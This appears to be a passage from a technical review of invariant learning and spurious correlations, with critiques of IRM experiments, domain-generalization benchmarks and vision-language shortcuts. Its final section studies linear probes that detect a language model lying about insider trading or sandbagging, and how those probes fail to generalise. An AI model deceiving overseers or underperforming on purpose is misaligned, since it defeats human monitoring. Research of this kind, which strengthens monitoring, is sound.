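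The bottleneck may help by shortening this process. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, in their two-dimensional version of the problem, the bottleneck makes the spurious weight shrink faster relative to the invariant weight. In one case, where the background matches the shape 90% of the time, the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight falls to 0.001 with the bottleneck while it is still at least 0.09 under ERM.

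IB-IRM, the method the researchers recommend when the type of problem is unknown, solved Example 2 with three environments but had an error of 0.43 with six. Their theorem covers both cases, so the failure comes from the practical version of the method, which replaces the exact constraint and the entropy with two penalties.

Example 3 matches the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, in which IRM needs more environments than spurious dimensions. With three environments and five spurious dimensions, every method did about as well as guessing. With six environments, IRM's error fell to 0.14. Aubin and colleagues found the same turning point when they varied the number of environments from two to ten. Even with six environments, IRM didn't reliably reach the floor. Its error had a standard deviation of 0.18 across repetitions, so some runs probably came close to the floor while others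 remained near chance.

ERM improved less, perhaps because it can use a linear boundary based only on spurious features. For six random directions in five dimensions, there is a 31 in 32 chance that some such boundary puts the class averages of all six environments on the correct side. IRM's constraint excludes this boundary because the best weights differ between environments.

The floor in Example 3 is 0.013 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, which fits the oracle's error of 0.01. But in the notation of both papers, 0.1 is the variance, which would give a floor of 0.24.

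### More dimensions than examples

Wald and colleagues tested their theorem about interpolation on simulated data from their Gaussian model. They drew 800 examples from one environment and 100 from another, as in the earlier numerical example, and then increased the number of dimensions. They compared ERM, their two-stage rule and five methods meant to produce invariance or robustness, including IRMv1 and VREx.

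In low dimensions, the five methods had much lower worst-case error than ERM. Beyond about 100 dimensions, they began to fit the training data perfectly, and their worst-case error moved towards ERM's. IRMv1 became nearly identical to ERM. The two-stage rule did not fit the training data perfectly, and it kept its advantage as the dimension grew. The theorem applies only to methods that separate the training data with a margin, and these simulations show that several popular methods do so in high dimensions. Wald and colleagues also prove that the IRMv1 penalty itself favours large margins when the data are separable.

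Wald and colleagues then used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. A linear classifier identified the type of bird from random features supplied by a pretrained network. They measured how much the false negative rate, the share of positive examples that the classifier misses, differed between the two backgrounds. A penalty on this difference reduced it for an ordinary linear classifier with few features, but had no effect at about 1,000 features or more, when the classifier began to interpolate. In the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

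This supports the claim that interpolation can make a penalty ineffective, but it does not measure how far the classifier's error is from the floor, because a classifier can have equal false negative rates on two backgrounds by being equally bad on both. The two-stage method also differed from the rule in the theorem because it used the same data in both stages.

### Sample size and the diversity of environments

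Zhou and colleagues tested their theory of sample size on simulated data with 20 features, four of them invariant, in four environments. To reach the same accuracy, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as an exhaustive search over all sets of four features. The fast methods went abruptly from failing to succeeding at a certain sample size, while exhaustive search did well throughout.

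The experiment shows a threshold for the fast methods, not the statistical limit. The paper presents this threshold as the phase transition from its theorem, but under that theorem every method fails below the critical sample size, including exhaustive search. The experiment doesn't test the paper's hardness theorem either, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. With 20 features there are only 4,845 sets, and a computer can check them all quickly.

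The accuracy of the selection depended more on how much the environments differed than on sample size. When the spurious correlations varied little (a separation of 0.1), the selected features were right 20% of the time, no better than picking four of the 20 at random. At a separation of 0.6, the selection was always right.

The paper also reports test accuracy on Colored MNIST for two sizes of training set. "Colour suppression" is a method that explicitly discourages the network from using colour:

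| Training images | ERM | IRM | Colour suppression | Greyscale oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 74.5% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.5% | 93.0% |

IRM's distance from the oracle fell from 10 points to 2, but ERM's also fell, from 13 to 3. The test labels cannot contain 25% noise, because that would limit the oracle to about 75% accuracy. The results are therefore not comparable with the original ones, and ERM's 90% accuracy does not mean that it overcame the problem that reduced it to 17% in 2019.

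Zhou and colleagues also varied how much the reliability of colour differed between environments. They measured accuracy on the worst group of test images:

| Difference in colour reliability | ERM | IRM | IRM's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 61% | 7 points |
| 0.8 | 76% | 84% | 8 points |

The researchers conclude that diverse environments are necessary for invariant learning. Worst-group accuracy rose by more than 20 points, but almost equally for both methods. When the difference between environments is zero, they contain no information about which feature is spurious, so IRM's 7-point advantage there must have another cause, such as a general restraint on the size of the network's outputs.

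ERM's improvement has a simple explanation if there were two training environments of equal size. Two probabilities that differ by 0.8 have an average between 0.4 and 0.6, so colour is almost useless for predicting the label in the pooled data, and learning it would barely reduce ERM's training error. Similarly, reducing the correlation between bird and background on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy from 68% to 84% for ERM and from 74% to 86% for IRM.

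### Shortcuts planted in text

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted spurious features in Amazon book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They passed each text through DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model whose weights they kept fixed, and trained only a linear classifier on its output. ERM and IRMv1 therefore searched the same set of linear classifiers.

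They created the spurious correlation in three ways. In the first, they inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text according to its label. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. In the third, they inserted nothing but selected texts so that an existing property, such as length, was correlated with the label. Each correlation was strong in both training environments, but stronger in one of them, and it was reversed in testing. The table gives test accuracy for ERM and then IRM, averaged over three runs:

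| Source of the correlation | Book reviews | News articles | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word depends on label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Hidden variable | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection of texts | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM was better in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 points. But it was 2 to 12 points worse on new data from the training environments, where the spurious feature was still useful.

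The distance from the floor is unknown because the study did not train an oracle on texts without the planted feature. IRM probably made some use of the inserted words. When the word depended on the label, IRM's accuracy on book reviews fell from 75.8% in the training environments to 67.2% in testing, and the inserted words were the only systematic difference between the two.

Grunenwald and colleagues then tested a less artificial feature, gender, which is naturally correlated with profession in a collection of biographies. They resampled the biographies so that 99% of the people in one training environment and 80% in the other had the more common gender for their profession, while nobody in the test set did. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised the average test accuracy from 43% to 79%.

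Another experiment placed the name Morgan Freeman in positive film reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The two training environments differed in how consistently the name matched the review:

| Test reviews | ERM | IRM, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| All three together | 73.9% | 70.4% |

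ERM has higher average accuracy than IRM, but its worst-case error is also higher, at 43% compared with 33%. Choosing by average accuracy alone would favor ERM, which depends more on the actor's name.

The strong penalty also made IRM overcorrect on positive reviews. Inserting the misleading name raised accuracy on these reviews by 5 points, so the classifier had learned to treat that name as evidence of a positive review. On negative reviews, the misleading name still lowered accuracy by 15 points. The two effects average to a drop of only 5 points, which makes the classifier look more invariant than it is.

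### Tuning and the scale of the penalty

Users of IRMv1 must choose the weight of its penalty. Grunenwald and colleagues chose the weight for their main experiments by comparing accuracy in the reversed environment. This gave IRM information that would be unavailable before deployment, while ERM has no corresponding setting to adjust. That advantage probably did not cause the largest differences between IRM and ERM, which arose when the inserted word depended on the label. In that case, with the label noise used in the main experiments, IRM beat ERM by a wide margin at every weight they tried.

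In the paper's tuning results for the hidden-variable case, ERM beats IRM in all twelve combinations of dataset and noise level, whatever the penalty weight, even though the paper states that IRM was consistently better. On news articles, ERM's accuracy is between 78% and 88% in the tuning results but 24% in the main ones. The paper does not explain the difference, so its evidence on this kind of correlation is weak.

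Aubin and colleagues tuned on held-out data from the training environments, which avoids using test information but favours spurious features. In the original Colored MNIST, predicting from colour is correct on 85% of such data and predicting from shape on 75%, so this procedure would choose a penalty too weak to stop the model from relying on colour. Poor tuning may therefore explain some of IRM's failures in the unit tests.

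How well the IRM penalty works also depends on the size of the true weights. In *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation*, Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) took the regression task from the original IRM paper, where every true weight is 1, and drew the weights at random instead. IRM beat ERM in all four versions of the task when the weights had a typical size of 0.35, but lost in all four when the typical size was 0.1.

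One possible reason is that the penalty depends more strongly on scale than the loss does. If all labels and predictions become 3.5 times smaller, the squared loss becomes about 12 times smaller, but the penalty, which is a squared gradient of that loss, becomes about 150 times smaller. The same penalty weight then has about a twelfth of its former influence. This can be only part of the explanation, because Xiao and Madhyastha changed the true weights without rescaling the noise. Still, a test with a single set of true weights can make IRM look reliably better or reliably worse than ERM.

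### How simple the planted features are

Most planted features are much simpler than the background of a photograph, so success with a colour or an inserted word is weak evidence of success on natural images. In Example 3, three environments were already too few for five spurious dimensions.

Planted features are also easy to remove once someone has identified them. Ordinary ERM trained on greyscale versions of the digits came closer to the floor than IRM did, without comparing environments. Invariant learning would be most useful for spurious features that nobody has noticed, but researchers can't arrange for the training environments to differ in the right way when they don't know what the feature is.

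## Evidence from natural data and from linear probes on language models

In natural data, researchers don't control how much a spurious feature's relation to the label changes, and they don't know the error floor. But natural data can show whether real changes in environment are severe enough to raise the error of a classifier that uses spurious features.

### The DomainBed comparison

For several years, the best-known evidence suggested that they were not. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with eight other methods, including IRM, on seven image datasets. Their test suite, DomainBed, holds back one environment for testing and trains on the others, then repeats this for each environment. Every method got 20 random choices of settings, such as the penalty weight, and the study required 45,900 trained networks. The table gives average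 test accuracy:

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Data from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average, but IRM did much better than ERM on one of the seven datasets, Colored MNIST. With settings chosen on the test environment, IRM had an accuracy of 70.2% on Colored MNIST, compared with 58.5% for ERM. On the other six datasets, its average was 1.8 points below ERM's. According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven in which the environment changes how images relate to labels. In the others, it probably changes only the kind of image, for example from photographs to cartoons.

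In DomainBed, IRM lost its advantage over ERM on Colored MNIST when settings were chosen on the training environments, and both had an accuracy of about 52%. The two-bit example explains the 52% if the colours disagree with the labels at the original rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. When either of the first two environments is held out, colour is almost useless in the pooled training data, so ERM learns the shape and has an accuracy of 75%. When the third is held out, ERM relies on colour and has an accuracy of 10%. The average accuracy is 53%, but the worst-case error is 90%. DomainBed is therefore good evidence that ERM is hard to beat on average when the relation between features and label is mostly stable, but it provides little evidence about worst-case error.

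Later comparisons reached similar results. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, found that invariant methods resisted label noise better than ERM in synthetic experiments, but that this robustness did not reliably improve accuracy on real benchmarks. They conjecture that spurious features harm ERM less in practice than in theory. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to clinical data. Invariant methods clearly beat ERM only when the added correlation was so strong that ERM did worse than chance after the correlation was reversed. Even then, they did much worse than ERM trained without the added correlation.

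Most networks in these comparisons are pretrained on a large image collection before they are trained on the training environments. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that high test accuracy may come from this pretraining, especially when the test images resemble those in the collection. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* raises the same doubt about newer methods, which start from networks pretrained on web-scale data.

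### Does accuracy carry over to new environments?

A 2021 study by Miller and others tested many models on new data from their training environments and on data from other environments. The two accuracies rose together, almost along a straight line after rescaling, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Many researchers concluded that harmful spurious features are rare, because models that owed their higher accuracy to such features should have done worse in the other environments.

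The two-bit example shows a weakness in this inference. A classifier that follows the colour is more accurate than one that follows the shape whenever $b$ is below 0.25. Under a mild change of environment, such as from $b = 0.1$ to $b = 0.2$, accuracies in the two environments are therefore positively related even across classifiers that differ only in their use of a spurious feature.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive general conditions under which a change of environment exposes reliance on spurious features. When these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes such a condition in words, requiring the spurious correlation to reverse or become much weaker in testing.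 Salaudeen and colleagues found accuracy on the line in most of the leading datasets they audited, and concluded that these datasets cannot test robustness to spurious features.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article on the audit, gives a medical example. In one set of lung images, patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube could miss untreated patients, but it would still score well on a benchmark whose test images show tubes just as often.

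This argument explains why benchmarks like DomainBed could not settle the question, but it does not show that harmful changes are common. Benchmarks chosen because accuracy on the line fails on them are better tests of robustness, but they are less representative of what happens in practice. ERM may still be the best choice for a user whose new environment resembles the rejected benchmarks.

### Inverse relations in natural data

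Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence of harm in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They used Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. They froze all but the last layer of ten pretrained networks and retrained that layer as a linear classifier, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes over the data. For nearly every network, changing the number of passes moved accuracy at the training hospitals and at the test hospital in opposite directions.

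The range of accuracies was narrow, so Teney and colleagues trained about 24,000 more linear classifiers with a penalty that made them rely on different features. Among these, accuracy at the test hospital rose with accuracy at the training hospitals up to a point, then fell as accuracy at the training hospitals increased further. The pattern was not visible in a graph that combined all ten networks and showed only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed it because they sampled too narrow a range of models. They found inverse relations in four of five further datasets, including one of scientific abstracts from different periods.

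Linear classifiers on frozen features are close to the setting of the floor theorem, under which such a trade-off can occur only when the invariant features are partially informative. But the theorem assumes that a linear classifier can express the labelling rule, which may not be possible with the frozen features. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the invariant features are fully or partially informative.

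*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the relation. In the paper's version of Colored MNIST, the relation was negative when networks fitted noisy labels perfectly, but positive when the labels were clean or training stopped early. This agrees with the earlier theorems on interpolation, in which memorizing exceptions allows a classifier to keep relying on a spurious feature.

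Across a set of models, accuracy in the training environment can correlate positively with accuracy on the whole test set but negatively with accuracy on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained up to 4,200 models per dataset. Their algorithm, OODSelect, then searched the test data for a subset on which the models with higher training-environment accuracy did worse. The largest such subsets ranged from 6% of a set of sketches to about 75% of a set of chest X-rays. For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on all the test images and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images.

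The search did not simply overfit to particular models, because the researchers measured the correlations on models they had not used for selection. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Label noise also seems an unlikely explanation for the inverse correlation. It could create one, because a classifier matches a wrong label only when it misclassifies the image, but the correlation was near zero on the images that most models get wrong, where mislabelled images should be common.

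In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. This describes average accuracy over a subset, not accuracy on each image in it. Images that every model classifies correctly do not affect which model does best, so the search can include many of them without losing the inverse relation. So the share of patients for whom the more accurate models are worse could be much smaller than 75%.

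### Adjusting to the test environment

Discarding spurious features often means losing useful information. Eastwood and colleagues argue in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) that a classifier can instead learn how to use these features in each new environment, without labels from it. In their method, a classifier based on invariant features first labels the new inputs. These labels contain mistakes but are good enough to train a second classifier on the spurious features. The method then corrects for the mistakes and combines the two classifiers.

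The two-bit example shows why this can work even if $b$ is unknown. Given the independence assumed there, shape and colour disagree with each other at the rate

$$d = 0.25\,(1-b) + 0.75\,b = 0.25 + 0.5\,b.$$

Measuring $d$ requires no labels. If shape and colour disagree on 70% of the new images, $b$ must be 0.9, so predicting the opposite of the colour reduces the error from 25% to 10%. In the three original environments, with $b = 0.1$, $0.2$ and $0.9$, this method has a worst-case error of 20%, which is below the floor of 25%. The theorem still holds, because it covers only classifiers that apply one fixed rule in every environment. If $b = 0.5$ is also allowed, the worst-case error rises to 25%, because colour is then uninformative.

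The method needs the invariant and spurious features to be independent given the label within each environment, and the invariant features to be informative in the test environment. Unlabelled data alone cannot confirm the independence. Suppose colour depends only on shape and does not match it on 70% of images. The unlabelled images would have the same mix of shapes and colours as before, but predicting the opposite of the colour would now give an error of 40%, compared with 25% for following the shape.

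Adjustment also takes data and time. With 20 unlabelled images, the estimate of $b$ in the example has a standard error of about 0.2, compared with 0.03 for 1,000 images. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) write in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that existing adaptation methods often perform poorly when unlabelled test data are scarce or spurious correlations dominate the training data. They propose a method that allows for errors in both the estimated test inputs and the learned relation between inputs and labels.

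In some uses, the classifier cannot be adjusted. A hospital has to diagnose its first patient before it has collected images from others, and a stream of inputs may mix environments or change faster than anyone can measure. The classifier must then stay fixed, and the error floor applies if the other assumptions hold.

### Spurious cues in vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images learn from such large and varied data that nobody can list the spurious correlations in advance, so *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looks for them in a model's errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 11,225 of 55,911 benchmark questions incorrectly. GPT-4o itself classified 1,717 of these errors as caused by spurious cues, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these classifications. For example, an umbrella leads a model to call the weather rainy although the sun is visible.

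For each accepted error, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a cue if it reduced the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 cues, each with one original question and ten synthetic ones.

None of the 15 models tested got more than 37.9% of the original questions right, which is below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On the synthetic images with the cue, the best accuracy was 51.5%, while accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions was between 64% and 85%. Part of this gap is due to selection, since GPT-4o had already got every original question wrong. The ordinary questions may also have been easier for reasons unrelated to the cues. All 15 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

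Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models, which means training them further, and tested them on cues that they had not seen in this training:

| Model | Further training | Questions with unseen cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Synthetic images with cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mixture with ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |
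| Llama 3.2 11B | None | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Synthetic images with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Mixture with ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% |

The researchers suggest that the models learned to avoid shortcuts and pay attention to the whole scene. But the cue in the synthetic images always pointed to a wrong answer, so the models may instead have learned to reject the most obvious answer. This would also raise accuracy on unseen misleading cues and lower it on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Testing the fine-tuned models on images where the cue points to the right answer would help separate the two explanations.

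### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. For example, a probe can be trained to detect whether the model is being deceptive. Probes take little compute, but a probe trained on one kind of deception may rely on features specific to that kind.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios in which the model could lie, then tested the probes on three other datasets. In two, the model acts as a trader who has used inside information and either reports on the trade or answers a direct question about it. In the third, called Sandbagging, the model is instructed to do badly on some tasks.

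They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Chance is 0.5. On the direct question about trading, the role-play probe scored 0.874, close to the 0.950 of a probe trained on that dataset. The other two datasets were harder:

| Probe | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
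| Trained on role-play, 19 directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, directions chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The directions are principal components, the combinations of activations that vary most across the role-play data. Yoo and Skapars kept the top 100 and searched for the subset that worked best on each test dataset. With about 8 to 15 components, a probe whose weights were learned only from role-play nearly matched one trained on the test data. The activations therefore contained the information, but ordinary training gave too much weight to directions that did not transfer.

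This search used test labels, so it shows what is possible but can't be used in practice. As an alternative, GPT-5-mini read the examples with the highest and lowest values along each direction and rated how likely the direction was to help in other settings. Directions that captured explicit yes-or-no answers often got low ratings, and one that captured hedged, defensive wording got the highest rating given. Selecting directions by these ratings closed 78% of the gap to the search on the insider-trading reports, but only 25% on Sandbagging.

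Yoo and Skapars also trained a probe on role-play, using only the directions that a probe trained on Sandbagging had weighted most heavily. The role-play probe did worse than chance on Sandbagging, so some of these directions probably indicated deception in one dataset and honesty in the other. This looks like a spurious feature whose relation to the label reverses.

They cite other recent work that found similar problems. Kirch and others (2026) and Kramár and others (2026), who studied probes for Google's Gemini models, found that good performance on familiar data does not always carry over to unfamiliar data. Wang and others (2025) report that probes for detecting malicious inputs fail to generalize.

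AUROC cannot be compared with the error floor because it does not depend on the threshold at which a score counts as deceptive. Of the 621 labelled Sandbagging responses, 375 are honest, so even a probe with an AUROC of 1 would misclassify 60% of all 621 if every score fell on the deceptive side of the threshold.

### Which assumptions the probes meet

The probes are linear, as the theorem on spurious weights requires, but one linear rule may not identify deception in every environment. Probes trained on each test dataset did well on that dataset, but these probes could have learned different rules. The search selected only five directions for more than one dataset, and none for all three.

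The label noise is also unknown. GPT-4o labelled the responses, and Yoo and Skapars discarded those labelled ambiguous, including 140 of the 371 role-play examples. If GPT-4o tends to mislabel hedged responses as deceptive, the wording helps predict the wrong labels, and the invariant features are only partially informative. A probe could then have an error below $q$ on some datasets by reproducing the wrong labels.

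The assumption that spurious values can be arbitrarily large is strictly false for a language model, because its finite vocabulary and maximum input length allow only finitely many sets of activations. Small spurious weights could therefore be harmless if a wide enough gap separated honest from deceptive responses. These data show no sign of such a gap, since even the probes trained on the test datasets ranked some honest responses above deceptive ones, although label noise could also cause this. Li and Xie's version of the result also assumes that every combination of invariant and spurious values can occur, and it is not known whether text can produce them all.

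The role-play training set has only 231 usable examples, while Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per layer for each piece of text, so many different linear classifiers can fit these examples. The set is also a single environment, and methods such as IRM need at least two to compare.
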